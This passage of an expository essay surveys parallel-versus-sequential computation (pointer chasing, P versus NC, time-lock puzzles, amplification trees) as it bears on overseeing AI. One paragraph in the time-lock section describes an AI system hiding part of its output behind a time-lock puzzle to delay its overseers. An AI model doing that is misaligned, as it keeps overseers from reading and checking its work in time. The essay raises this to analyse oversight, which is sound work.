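*Lower Bounds for the Distributed Computation of Degeneracy and k-Core* (2026), a paper on computing in networks, uses a variant of pointer chasing and cites an observation by Mittal about it. If the players may use only a thousandth as many rounds as the chain has links, methods that allow errors lose their advantage and need communication of the same order as methods that never err.

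Pointer chasing resembles oversight in which one reviewer has the communications, another has the technical records, and each finding shows where to look next on the other side. The bound does not apply if one person can read everything. Bob's list of references would take about 21 million bits, roughly as much as 440,000 words of plain text. A computer can process that easily, but it is a lot for a person to read, and a million real log entries would each contain much more than a reference. So the result matters most when nobody can read all the material, which is also a reason to divide the work in the first place.

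### Many questions in each round

Depth can remain a problem even if every worker can look at everything, because they may not know where to look. Huseynzade (2025), in *An Exact Rounds-versus-Queries Trade-off for Pointer Chasing*, considers a chain that runs through k tables with m entries each. In every round, a team chooses a batch of entries to read and then sees all of them at once. A computer-checked proof shows that with d rounds, where d is between 1 and k, the team must read exactly (k − d)m + d entries in the worst case. With ten tables of 1,000 entries, the figures are:

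| Rounds | Entries read |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10 |
| 9 | 1,009 |
| 5 | 5,005 |
| 1 | 9,001 |

Each round saved requires 999 more readings. Reading one whole table makes up for a missing round with the fewest readings, and reading parts of several tables instead takes at least as many.

To prove this, Huseynzade imagines an opponent who fills in the tables while the team reads them. The opponent gives every entry its own number as its value, so a chain that enters a table at entry 700 also leaves at entry 700. Answering 0 everywhere off the chain would give too much away, because a team that found only zeros in a table would know where the chain leaves it without knowing where it enters. The only entry that doesn't get its own number is the first unread entry on the chain. When the team reads it, the opponent redirects the chain to an entry that nobody has read yet, which can happen only once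 per round.

These numbers are small enough for a large team to read everything at once, but m is the number of possible states at each link. With 20-bit states, each round saved requires about a million readings, and with 1,000-bit states, saving even one is impossible. The same growth limits the doubling tables, but here the limit is proved without assumptions. The proof applies to tables with arbitrary contents that the team can learn only by looking them up. If the tables follow a known rule, as with the cellular automaton Rule 90, the team may be able to calculate where the chain goes.

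Similar limits hold for convex optimisation, which means finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Suppose the function has n variables, and the searcher can learn only its height and slope at chosen points. In each round the searcher may test any number of points up to some polynomial in n. Balkanski and Singer proved in *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization* (2018) that, for functions that may have sharp edges, testing many points per round is no better in the worst case than testing one, as long as the number of rounds stays below roughly n^(1/3). The error after r rounds shrinks only in proportion to 1/√r, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. Arkadi Nemirovski had proved a similar result in 1994, which Balkanski and Singer learned of later and credit in their paper.

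Their hard functions contain a hidden pattern of plus and minus signs, divided into blocks. Each block contributes one surface, a little lower than the one before it, and the searcher sees only the highest surface at each point. A searcher who doesn't yet know a block's signs will almost always choose points where an earlier block's surface is higher than that block's. Testing more points in the same round doesn't help because nearly all of them have this problem, and the searcher has to uncover the blocks one after another.

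Nie, Shyam and Bullins (2026), in *Bias-Reduced and Parallel Heavy-Tailed Stochastic Convex Optimization in ℓp Geometries*, report that later work extended the limit to about n^(1/2) rounds, and they prove corresponding bounds for other ways of measuring distance. Parallel testing helps when there are fewer settings or the required accuracy is higher. The best upper bounds listed in *Gradient-Free Methods for Stochastic Convex Optimization with Stochastic Functional Constraints* (2026) imply that with 10,000 settings and an allowed error of 0.01, about 460 rounds can replace 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. With a trillion settings and the same error, the lower bound applies and parallel testing gives essentially no gain.

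Other search problems need very few rounds. Balkanski and Singer mention the task of choosing a limited number of items when each new item adds less value the more one already has. The best known method for finding a good approximate solution used to take about n rounds, but newer methods take about log n. *Sharp Lower Bounds for Parallel Log-Concave Sampling* (Dogariu, 2026) is about drawing random samples from a smooth, single-peaked distribution in d dimensions. If the distribution is not too stretched, about log d rounds are necessary and sufficient.

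All these bounds assume that the workers learn about the object only by testing it. They are relevant to an auditor who can only give an AI system inputs and observe what it does, but an auditor who can also inspect its code or internal activations may find a shortcut that testing would not reveal.

### When the order is part of the task

*Intrinsic Sequentiality in P* (Wei, 2026), a preprint from March, seems to offer a much more general result. It describes a token that passes through N relay stations, like a parcel going from country to city to street. The input contains the complete address. At each station, the token's holder checks one part of the address, then either passes the token on or rejects it. Wei proves that this takes time proportional to N however many workers there are, and concludes that no NC circuit can "implement" the process.

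The proof assumes that nobody may copy the token and that it moves at most one station per time unit. It also treats each part of the address as unavailable until the token arrives, although the whole address is in the input. These assumptions alone make N steps unavoidable. But computing whether the token gets through is easy to parallelise, because the token has only a constant number of possible states. The reviewers' method for the 1,024-page log works here too, with one worker per station.

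Wei acknowledges that the standard definitions of P and NC are unchanged, and the result is not evidence that P differs from NC. It does describe procedures in which the order itself matters, such as a rule that five officials must approve a decision in turn, each after seeing the previous signature. Extra officials won't make that process faster, though changing the rule might. In pointer chasing, by contrast, the bounds cover every method the players could use, including ones that ignore the order of the chain.

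### Where the general questions stand

As of December 2026, it is unknown whether P equals NC. It is even unknown whether every problem in P is in NC¹, the class of problems with circuits whose depth is proportional to log n. Since NC¹ lies inside NC, proving P ≠ NC would also prove P ≠ NC¹.

The best-known plan for separating P from NC¹ uses the Karchmer–Wigderson game. Suppose one function decides from n facts whether a file is suspicious, and another decides from the verdicts on m files whether to shut a system down. Karchmer, Raz and Wigderson conjectured in the 1990s that the combined function needs about as much depth as the two functions' depths added together, so mixing the two levels of analysis would save almost no depth. If the conjecture holds for all functions, combining functions repeatedly gives a function that is in P but not in NC¹. This would not settle whether P equals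 NC, because the function built in the usual way has depth below (log n)² and so belongs to NC.

In the game for the combined function, the players' natural method is to find a file on which the two verdicts differ, and then a fact in that file. But they don't have to choose the file in advance, and might save bits by working on whichever file is easiest. Chukhin and colleagues proved in November 2026 that a choice among k different instances of a problem saves at most about log k + log n bits. This rules out one way the conjecture could have failed, though the same paper disproves one version of a proposed approach to proving it. The conjecture has been proved only in special cases.

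AI systems settled several famous questions in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, and one result went against what many researchers had assumed. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed in 1999, concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions with three variables each. According to the hypothesis, every algorithm for it needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, describes how OpenAI disproved this in October with an algorithm whose running time is, apart from a polynomial factor,

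2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

This result concerns work rather than depth. It still bears on P ≠ NC, because confidence in both conjectures came partly from long, unsuccessful searches for better algorithms. But the hypothesis failed by a narrow margin. If we ignore the big-O constant, the new exponent is about 0.97n for a million variables and falls to 0.5n only at 2^256 variables. P ≠ NC could still hold after an improvement that small. For example, a somewhat faster parallel simulation of Turing machines would still be far from the polylogarithmic time that NC requires.

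In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP. The proofs concern the permanent, which is the determinant without its minus signs, and circuits that add and multiply. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that such circuits for the permanent of an n × n table need at least about 2^((log n)^(4/3)) gates, up to a constant in the exponent, which is more than any polynomial. The obstacle is size rather than depth, since the flattening theorem of Valiant and colleagues would reduce any polynomial-size circuit for the permanent to a depth of about (log n)². The result does not imply a corresponding bound for Boolean circuits.

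A third result, which does concern Boolean circuits, is that circuits deciding whether all n items in a list are different need at least n times a power of log n gates. Earlier bounds for such problems grew only in proportion to n. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that Or Zamir and Ryan Williams found the result inside an OpenAI paper on matrix multiplication. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) adds a computer-checked proof of the step from the OpenAI paper's networks to ordinary Boolean circuits. The bound is again on size, and the problem is very easy to parallelise, because workers can compare all pairs at once and then combine the results in a tree.

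Experts have drawn different conclusions from these results, mostly about P ≠ NP. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the Exponential Time Hypothesis fell, then raised it to 96% after VP ≠ VNP. He thinks a proof could follow soon. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow writes that there are no good approaches and that he doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, by people or AI. A proof of P ≠ NP would still leave P versus NC open, because it would not show whether the problems in P can be solved in parallel.

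## Time-lock puzzles: sequential work tested in practice

Cryptographers have tried to design computations that stay slow even for an opponent with thousands of machines. Nobody has proved that any design succeeds. Unlike most problems in complexity theory, however, these designs have opponents who would gain from finding a shortcut, and the attempts have produced measured running times.

Time-lock puzzles were originally meant to keep a message unreadable until a set time. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, had in mind uses such as sealed auction bids and diaries that nobody can read for fifty years. This requires a task that extra computers would not shorten. Encrypting the message with a key short enough for one computer to find in ten years by trying every possibility would not work, because 1,000 computers could split the search and finish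 in under four days.

### Repeated squaring

Their solution is to square a number, keep only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number n, and do the same to the remainder, t times in all. The puzzle's maker chooses n as the product of two large primes and keeps the primes secret. With the primes 11 and 23, n is 253, and ten squarings starting from 2 give:

```
2 → 4 → 16 → 3 → 9 → 81 → 236 → 36 → 31 → 202 → 71
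```

The third squaring, for example, gives 256, which leaves a remainder of 3. A solver who knows only n must find each remainder before computing the next.

The maker can skip most of the chain. The maker first subtracts 1 from each prime and multiplies the results, which gives 10 × 22 = 220. Euler's theorem implies that the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every 220 powers, so any exponent can be replaced by its remainder after division by 220. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2^10, or 1,024, and dividing 1,024 by 220 leaves 144. The answer is therefore the remainder of 2^144, or 2^128 × 2^16, after division by 253. The chain already contains the remainders of those two powers, 36 and 9. Their product is 324, which leaves 71 after division by 253.

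This shortcut saves almost no work for ten squarings, but the maker's work barely grows as the chain gets longer. For 1,000 squarings, the exponent 2^1,000 leaves a remainder of 56, which takes about ten small steps to compute. Since 2^56 = 2^32 × 2^16 × 2^8, the maker squares five times and multiplies the remainders of these three powers, 81 × 9 × 3 = 2,187, which leaves a remainder of 163 when divided by n. For 80 trillion squarings and an n of 2,048 bits, the maker needs about 2,100 squarings and some extra multiplications. The maker then adds the result to the key that encrypts the message, publishes the sum along with n and t, and throws the primes away.

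The toy chain is flawed because it returns to 4 after 21 squarings and then repeats. Rivest and colleagues expected randomly chosen large primes to make short cycles overwhelmingly unlikely. The doubling tables that shortened the shuffling task do not help either, because a 2,048-bit state has far too many possible values to tabulate.

They said only that repeated squaring seemed to be "intrinsically sequential". This claim is stronger than P ≠ NC. If P equalled NC, there would be a fast parallel method for any polynomial number of squarings. But proving P ≠ NC would not prove that squaring is sequential, because nobody has shown that repeated squaring is P-complete. A puzzle also has to be slow to solve for nearly every random choice of primes, not only in the worst case.

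### The 35-year puzzle

In 1999, for the 35th birthday of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, Rivest created LCS35, a puzzle whose solution would open a time capsule about 35 years later. He later explained in *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions* how he chose the number of squarings it would take. A computer of the time did about 3,000 squarings per second in Java. Rivest assumed that computers would get 22% faster each year until 2012 and 7.5% faster each year after that, which gave a total of about 80 trillion squarings. On this forecast, someone who always had the newest machine would do more than nine tenths of them after 2012, so starting late would delay the solution only slightly.

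Two solutions came in 2019. Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, used an ordinary Intel Core i7 processor and finished on 15 April. Rivest (2019), in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*, gives the computing time as three years and three months, while MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* puts it at three and a half years. A team led by Simon Peffers finished on 10 May after two months, using an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for a single task. The average speeds follow from these times:

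| Method | Squarings per second | Time for 80 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Java, 1999 | 3,000 | about 840 years |
| Fabrot's processor | about 780,000 | 3 years 3 months |
| The Peffers team's FPGA | about 15 million | 2 months |

Both did all the squarings one after another. In MIT CSAIL's announcement, Rivest said that this part of the challenge "remains unbroken", but that a single squaring took far fewer resources than predicted. Some of the gain came from parallel work inside each squaring, which Rivest and colleagues had allowed for in 1996. Squaring a long number involves many small products that a circuit can compute at once, and Erdinç Öztürk's algorithm for the FPGA avoids most of the waiting for carries. The number of squarings stayed the same, but each took about a five-thousandth of the time. Likewise, 1,000 ten-minute reviews done in sequence take 167 hours, but they would take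 less if each review became faster.

Rivest's new puzzle, CSAIL2019, requires 2^56 squarings, about 900 times as many as his earlier one. Its n has 3,072 bits, according to ScienceBlogs' *Ron Rivest publishes new time lock puzzle* (2019). According to MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations*, the puzzle should last until at least 2034. At the FPGA team's speed it would take about 150 years, even if squaring the longer numbers took no extra time, so the 2034 date also depends on a guess about future hardware.

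LCS35 alone is weak evidence that nobody can shorten the chain, because few people seem to have tried. Rivest did not know that anyone was working on it. But RSA, a widely used encryption and signature system, also depends on long chains of squarings modulo a product of two primes, and hardware makers have wanted to speed these up for decades. That evidence is also limited, because a busy web server can process many signatures in parallel, so the time each one takes may not matter much. More recently, developers of blockchains such as Ethereum have wanted delays that nobody can shorten, to generate random numbers that no participant can bias.

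### Whether a shortcut would reveal the primes

In 2020 two groups proved that certain kinds of shortcut would also let the solver factor n into its two primes. Jonathan Katz, Julian Loss and Jiayu Xu considered methods that can examine the digits of every number involved, but can make new numbers only by multiplying earlier ones, two at a time.

The toy puzzle shows why such a method would reveal the primes. Each round of multiplications can at most double the largest exponent, however many workers take part. After nine rounds, no exponent is above 512, but the answer is 2^1,024. A solver who reaches 71 in nine rounds must therefore have found it as a smaller power of 2. Suppose it was 2^144, as in the maker's shortcut. The two exponents differ by 880, and halving 880 until it is odd gives 55. Dividing 2^55 by 253 leaves a remainder of 208, and dividing 208² by 253 leaves 1. So 208² − 1,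 which is 207 × 209, is a multiple of 253, although neither 207 nor 209 is. Each must therefore be divisible by one of the two primes, and the factorizations are 207 = 9 × 23 and 209 = 19 × 11.

Lior Rotem and Gil Segev proved a similar result for methods that can also add, subtract and divide, but cannot look at the numbers' digits. They use the degree of a polynomial in place of the exponent, much as the earlier argument used degree to limit how far arithmetic circuits can be flattened.

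Neither theorem covers real computers, which can combine all these operations. Tibor Jager and Jörg Schwenk had pointed out in 2009 that results proved under a ban on looking at digits can be misleading. Under the ban, computing the Jacobi symbol, a standard quantity in number theory, is as hard as factoring, even though it is easy for a real computer.

A modest speedup is known in principle. Paul Beame, Stephen Cook and James Hoover showed in the 1980s that a circuit can raise an L-bit number to the L-th power in a depth only a constant factor greater than that of one multiplication. For 2,048-bit numbers, this merges 11 squarings into a single, deeper step. The circuit would be enormous, and the constant factor could cancel the gain. Even if it didn't, 80 trillion squarings would still require a chain of about 7 trillion steps.

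### MinRoot, a slow function with a parallel shortcut

Another design has held up less well. Dmitry Khovratovich, Mary Maller and Pratyush Ranjan Tiwari proposed MinRoot for Ethereum in 2022. Each step adds two numbers and finds the fifth root of the sum modulo a public prime of about 255 bits, which is the number whose fifth power equals the sum modulo that prime. Finding the root takes a chain of about 250 squarings, plus some multiplications, but checking it takes only three multiplications. Without the addition, anyone could merge all the roots into one by reducing the exponent. The maker of a time-lock puzzle needs a secret to take this shortcut, but with a public prime modulus no secret is needed.

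In 2024 Alex Biryukov and colleagues, including Khovratovich, showed that the chain inside each root can be shortened, which the designers had assumed was impossible. An example with the prime 47 shows the basic idea. The fifth roots of 2 and 3, computed in advance, are 28 and 14. Since 12 is 2 × 2 × 3, its root is 28 × 28 × 14 = 10,976, which leaves 25 after division by 47. The number 37 is not a product of 2s and 3s, but multiplying it by 9 gives 333, which leaves 4. The root of 37 is therefore the root of 4 divided by the root of 9, which is 4. To confirm, 4^5 is 1,024, which leaves 37.

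For a 255-bit prime, very few multipliers lead to a product of small primes, so a huge number of workers have to try different ones at once. When one succeeds, they can multiply the prepared roots together in a tree. This makes each step of the chain faster, but the number of steps stays the same because each sum depends on the previous root.

The hardware for the attack may also be impractical to build. If computing a root normally takes a microsecond, the processors must all be within 300 metres of one another, because no signal can travel farther in that time. Still, the attack refuted the design's underlying assumption only two years after the design was published. It exploited a property of multiplication, unrelated to the order of the steps, that makes it useful to compute the roots of small primes before the input is known.

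### The factoring results of 2026

Extra computers can also defeat repeated squaring without speeding up the chain, by finding the primes. Factoring divides well among machines. On 19 September 2026, Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, announced the factors of an 896-bit number, found with the help of Anthropic's Claude. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, reports that Claude adapted existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs), and that the run took ten days on the equivalent of some 1,100 GPUs, about 30 GPU-years in total. The same machines could have opened a time-lock puzzle built on this number in ten days, even if it was meant to last a century.

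Sixteen days earlier, Eric Lu had factored RSA-260, which has 862 bits according to *New RSA number factored*. Lu apparently did this without AI, though Scientific American mentions conflicting reports. Both numbers are much shorter than the 2,048-bit number in LCS35. By the usual formula for the fastest published method, factoring a number of that size takes tens of billions of times as much work as factoring RSA-896. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, considers it still out of reach for non-quantum computers.

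Unpublished results are harder to assess. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said jointly on 5 December that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected cryptographic systems, but said the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers were unaffected. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that US agencies see no "immediate and widespread threat".

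Outsiders disagree about what the labs found. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the National Security Agency's advice that the problem lies in 256-bit elliptic curves, a different family of systems from RSA, and notes that the agency still accepts RSA as a stopgap. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already listed the same stopgaps. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes a post in which the chief executive of Cloudflare, a network company that had been briefed, advised people to assume that RSA was affected too.

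A weakness in elliptic curves would not affect repeated squaring, but faster factoring or a large quantum computer would give everyone the puzzle maker's shortcut. That is a reason to trust such puzzles less over decades, but no published result speeds up the squarings for someone who does not know the primes.

A hash function scrambles its input into a short string. A chain that applies one repeatedly has no secret primes that a solver could find and use as a shortcut. If the function behaved like a table of random answers, computing the chain would take one round per link, much as in pointer chasing. The drawback is that the puzzle's maker has no shortcut either.

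### Puzzles and ordinary reasoning

Repeated squaring has withstood attack on large, randomly chosen cases, which a reduction cannot guarantee for any problem. But cryptographers picked this function because it lacks the features that make work easy to divide. Every squaring mixes all the digits, and a single wrong digit makes the final answer useless. A reviewer of a safety argument, by contrast, can often continue from a rough summary of the earlier parts and may reach the right verdict despite a small mistake. The puzzles are therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary reasoning forms a chain of steps that nobody can shorten.

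An AI system that wants to delay its overseers could use a time-lock puzzle to encrypt part of its output in well under a second, so that reading it would take months however many reviewers and computers were available. Overseers who notice this can reject the output, rather than solve the puzzle, and require a version they can read.

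## What a tree of short tasks can and cannot compute

Workers in a decomposition tree have fewer ways to share information than the gates of a circuit. A gate can send its result to any number of later gates, while a worker reports only to whoever asked the question. Suppose each worker sees one short question, does a bounded amount of work, may ask up to b subquestions, and returns a short answer. The material under review can be long, but each worker can look up only a few items in it, for example by page and line number. Workers on different branches cannot talk to each other, and each worker forgets everything after answering.

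Long before anyone proposed amplification, Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer (1981) studied almost the same arrangement in *Alternation*. They defined a machine that can split into several processes, each of which communicates only with its parent and its offspring. Each process reports yes or no to its parent and then stops, and the parent combines the reports with an AND or an OR. Their theorems apply to decomposition trees with little change. What a tree can compute depends mainly on its height and the maximum length of its questions.

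### Shallow trees and relays

With two subquestions per worker and a height of 20, a tree has about a million questions at the bottom. If every worker sends out both subquestions at once, the questions reach the bottom after 20 time slots and the combined answer returns after about 20 more. Such a tree can total a set of accounts or search a million log entries for a forbidden command. In general, a height proportional to log n is enough to give each of n items its own worker while keeping the number of workers polynomial. But trees of this height can only solve problems in NC, so if P differs from NC, they cannot solve any P-complete problem.

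This limit still holds if workers ask short subquestions one after another. They can then use the first answer to choose the second question, and in the extreme case all the workers at the bottom act in turn. But if every question is 20 bits long, there are only about a million different questions, and another team could prepare all the answers. It would start with the questions that need no help, use those answers for the questions that need one level of help, and continue upwards. Twenty rounds of look-ups cover the whole tree, so the problem is in NC. The doubling tables for the shuffling task work on the same principle.

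Using long questions avoids the limit but takes more time. Suppose a question contains a 1,000-bit state and asks for the state 1,024 steps later. Repeatedly halving the number of steps, as with the shuffles, gives a tree of only ten levels, but its 1,024 bottom workers have to act in sequence because each needs the complete state that the previous one produced.

This is in effect a relay, in which each worker takes over the state, advances the computation a little and hands it on. A relay can run any step-by-step computation whose state fits into what the workers can hand over, but it saves no time. Thirty people with a day each could in principle do what one person does in a month, but they would need at least a month, plus the time they spend reading one another's notes.

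### Tall trees and the midpoint question

Trees become far more powerful if both their height and the length of the questions may grow polynomially with the input. Chandra and colleagues proved that polynomial-time alternating machines solve exactly the problems in PSPACE, those that one computer can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time. PSPACE contains all of P, and most researchers believe it is larger. One problem in PSPACE is deciding who wins a game of Go with a limited number of turns if both sides play perfectly. *AI safety via debate* (2018) proves that debates with a polynomial-time judge can also solve everything in PSPACE, and according to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), the judge needs only about log n queries.

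Trees of this kind cannot solve problems outside PSPACE, because one worker could do every task in the tree with limited notes. The worker would finish one branch before starting the next, and keep notes only on the questions along the path from the current one to the top. A tree of height 100, with one page of notes per question, would require 100 pages, even if it had 2^100 questions at the bottom.

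To show that trees can solve *everything* in PSPACE, Chandra and colleagues adapted a method that Walter Savitch had published in 1970. The top question is whether state A leads to state B in 2^k steps. If it does, the computation must pass through some state M halfway, so the workers try every possible M:

```
Does A lead to B in 8 steps?
    Yes, if for some state M:
        A leads to M in 4 steps   AND   M leads to B in 4 steps
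        |
        Yes, if for some state N:
            A leads to N in 2 steps   AND   N leads to M in 2 steps
            ...
```

After k halvings, each question is about a single step, which one worker can check. Nobody has to wait for the true halfway state, because workers check every candidate in parallel.

The tree needs many workers. A state of s bits has 2^s possible values, so each question leads to 2^s candidates with two subquestions each, or 2^(s+1) subquestions in all. With k levels of halving, the bottom of the tree has 2^(k(s+1)) questions. For 32 applications of the rule that shuffles 64 items, s is 6 and k is 5, which gives 2^35, or about 34 billion. Applying the rule in order takes 32 look-ups, and the doubling tables take 320. Only about 25,000 different questions can arise in this tree, one for each pair of items and each number of steps, but the workers are separated,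 so they answer the same ones repeatedly.

The wait may not be short either. If a worker can ask only two subquestions, handing out 64 candidates takes six levels, and splitting the path in half takes one more. The 32 shuffles then need 5 × 7 = 35 levels, slightly more than the chain they were meant to replace. In general there are k(s + 1) levels:

| Size of state | Steps in the chain | Levels in the tree | Questions at the bottom |
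|---|---|---|---|
| 6 bits | 32 | 35 | about 34 billion |
| 20 bits | about 1 million | 420 | about 10^126 |
| 1,000 bits | 1,024 | 10,010 | about 10^3,013 |
| 100 bits | about 10^30 | 10,100 | about 10^3,040 |

The midpoint method therefore reduces elapsed time only when the chain is much longer than the state. A chain of 10^30 steps on a 100-bit state is the sort of computation that would separate PSPACE from P, if the two differ. Most reviews instead involve a modest number of steps and a large state.

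Another kind of question avoids large states. In the grid that records the run of a Turing machine, each square depends on three squares in the row above. To find out what is in cell 40 after step 1,000, a worker can ask three people about cells 39, 40 and 41 after step 999. Each question is short because it contains only two numbers. Chandra and colleagues used questions of this type to prove that processes with only about log n bits of memory each can solve exactly the problems in P. But the tree has one level for each step of the run, so it is no faster than the machine. It is also extremely wasteful, since a run of 1,000 steps produces 3^1,000 questions at the bottom, or about 10^477, although only about a million squares of the grid matter.

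*Weak HCH accesses EXP* applies the same recursion to amplification. A 100-digit number can name any of 10^100 steps, so a short question can refer to any step of an exponentially long computation. If the tree's height is unlimited, HCH can solve every problem in EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. The proof assumes that each person can carry out any polynomial-time procedure without mistakes.

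One reader of these proofs objected that nobody can build a physical machine that solves problems outside P. If the ideal tree solves such problems, no real system can match it, and a safety argument about the ideal tree may not apply to the real system. Their author replied that the proofs are best taken as analogies for comparing how powerful different proposals are in theory. That seems fair, since a class such as EXP describes which questions the idealised tree can answer in principle, even though a tree with 10^100 levels will never return an answer in practice.

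### How far any computation can be flattened

The midpoint method treats a computation as one chain with one large state. In the 1980s, Patrick Dymond and Martin Tompa found a method that uses more of the computation's structure. Two players, a doubter and a defender, play a game on a diagram in which each step has arrows from the few earlier results it uses. The doubter begins by challenging the final result. In each round, the defender places a pebble on a step, committing to a value for it. The doubter then either keeps the current challenge or challenges the newly pebbled step. The game ends when every result the challenged step uses has a pebble, because a single worker can then check that step.

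If the diagram is a simple chain, the defender should always put the pebble halfway between the challenged step and the last settled one. This is the midpoint method again, and it takes about 20 rounds for a chain of a million steps. Tangled diagrams take longer because the challenged step may depend on the start through many routes, and the defender has to block them all.

Dymond and Tompa proved that about T/log T rounds are enough for any diagram with T steps, provided that each step uses a bounded number of earlier results. Chan (2013) explains in *Just a Pebble Game* that an alternating machine can therefore do T steps of ordinary computation in about T/log T time. Ignoring constant factors, a million steps would take about 50,000 steps of time. The number of processes can be exponential in that time.

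That is a speedup of about 20, much less than the roughly 1,000 that Dymond and Tompa achieved with tables. The table method relies on a huge memory shared by all the processors, which workers in a tree lack. In the 1970s, Paul, Tarjan and Celoni constructed diagrams on which the game takes about T/log T rounds however well the defender plays, so pebbling cannot do better in general. Chan knew of no method that beats pebbling for a P-complete problem, and proved that none exists for circuits that obey an extra restriction.

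With a polynomial number of processors, the known general speedup is also a factor of about log T. Williams obtains it in *Parallelizing Time With Polynomial Circuits* by trying all possible histories of a short stretch of the computation at once. In a computation of a million steps, a stretch of about 20 steps has few enough possible histories to try. Longer stretches quickly become impractical because the number of processors grows exponentially with the speedup. Ignoring constants, a speedup of 20 takes about a million times as many processors, and a speedup of 100 takes about 10^30 times as many.

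Williams's circuits also use OR gates with any number of inputs. Such a gate works like an alarm that any one of a million reviewers can set off. Combining the reviewers' reports two at a time would instead take 20 levels and cancel the gain. Chan notes that these circuits save no depth once every gate has a bounded number of inputs.

In 2025 there was a striking advance on a related question, how much memory a computation needs. Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, proved that any computation taking t steps on a Turing machine with several tapes can be done in memory proportional to

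√(t log t)

The best previous bound, t/log t, had stood for 50 years. For a million steps, ignoring constants, the new bound is about 4,500 cells.

The proof turns the computation into a tree. It cuts the run into about 220 blocks of 4,500 steps each. Redoing a block requires the stretches of tape it uses, as earlier blocks left them. Each of those earlier blocks becomes a subquestion, and so on back to the start. Evaluating this tree in the ordinary way would take 4,500 cells of notes at each of 220 levels, or about a million cells, which saves no memory. But James Cook and Ian Mertz had recently found a way to evaluate such trees that reuses the same large piece of memory at every level and needs only a few extra bits per level to keep track of its place.

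This method saves memory but takes far more time. If every block depends on just two earlier ones, the tree can have 2^220 branches, or about 10^66, because the method recomputes the same blocks repeatedly. Processing a single block also takes time exponential in the block's length. For oversight, the theorem implies that a reviewer with a small notebook could in principle follow a very long computation, but in practice would never finish.

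Small memory and short parallel time are related. By the midpoint method, a computation that uses S cells of memory takes about S² alternating time, since there may be S halvings and writing down each candidate state takes S steps. With S = √(t log t), this is t log t, slightly longer than the original computation. Reducing memory to clearly below √t would also bring the alternating time below t, but nobody has found a way to do this. In 2025 Williams still described t/log t as the best known alternating time.

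### Moving sequential work into training

Distillation is the training step of amplification, in which the model learns to directly give the answers that a human reached with its help. The trained model then replaces all the lower levels of the tree, so nobody has to run them again.

This removes much of the waste, as one of the toy tasks used by Christiano and colleagues shows. The model sees 64 assignments and has to find the value of one variable. Each assignment either gives a variable a value or computes it from two earlier variables using a table. Suppose every variable from the third onwards combines the two before it. To find the 64th variable, fully separated workers would need over 10 trillion questions at the bottom of their tree, because they would recompute the early variables each time. With a model that can already answer questions about the 62nd and 63rd, the human needs two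 subquestions and one table look-up.

It also reduces the human's share of the work. Across the five toy tasks, Christiano and colleagues called the program that stood in for the human 6,000 to 24,000 times, while ordinary training on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. Training the model took about twice as much computation per question as ordinary training, but no extra elapsed time, because a second machine prepared the training answers in parallel.

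The sequential work now happens during training. A model cannot learn from answers that depend on harder subquestions until an earlier version of it can answer those subquestions, so a tree of height ten takes roughly ten successive rounds of learning. In practice the rounds overlap. When Christiano and colleagues tracked the shuffling task, the model learned to apply the rule two or three times first, and 32 to 63 times last. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) adds a safety check in which the human, assisted by the model, inspects the model whenever its training target changes, which would make each round longer. All of this happens before the model is put to use, which may help overseers who need a verdict quickly.

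Training can do only the work that many questions share. A new list of assignments that arrives after training still has to be worked through. The network in these experiments had six layers for reading the material and three for answering the question. A network with a fixed number of layers is a shallow circuit, and the assignments task is a version of the circuit value problem, because the table can contain the rule for a logic gate. If enlarging such a network without adding layers always let it handle longer lists, however the assignments depended on one another, then shallow circuits could solve this P-complete problem. Most researchers believe they cannot, even with a different circuit designed for each input length.

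The toy experiments do not contradict this. Four of the five tasks (shuffling, finding distances in a graph, finding the root of a tree and adding up selected values) have fast parallel methods. In the fifth, the assignments task, the first eight variables had given values and each later one combined two random predecessors, which keeps the chains short. A tree for the 64th variable has only about 14 questions at the bottom on average, and rarely more than ten levels. So the trained models succeeded on problems where a shallow method was available.

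Christiano and colleagues point out that the model may learn a completely different procedure from the one the human used to split the questions, and that treating a problem as a whole can be much more efficient than solving its parts separately. When a shortcut exists, training might find it. Otherwise the model can do the sequential work when the question arrives, by writing a long chain of thought, but this also takes time. At 100 tokens per second, for example, 100,000 tokens that each depend on the earlier ones take about 17 minutes. Extra copies of the model do not shorten this, though it is still far faster than a relay of people.

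Height also affects reliability. In the experiments, accuracy fell slightly with each level, because the team needs several correct subanswers to give one correct answer. Suppose that each worker above the bottom level asks two subquestions, that every worker independently has a 1% chance of making a mistake, and that any mistake spoils the final answer. A tree with five levels has 31 workers and a 73% chance of being right. With ten levels, there are 1,023 workers and the chance falls to about 1 in 30,000. Real trees can include cross-checks, and many mistakes do no harm, but a tall tree still needs either very reliable workers or some way to catch errors.

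### The dispute over factored cognition

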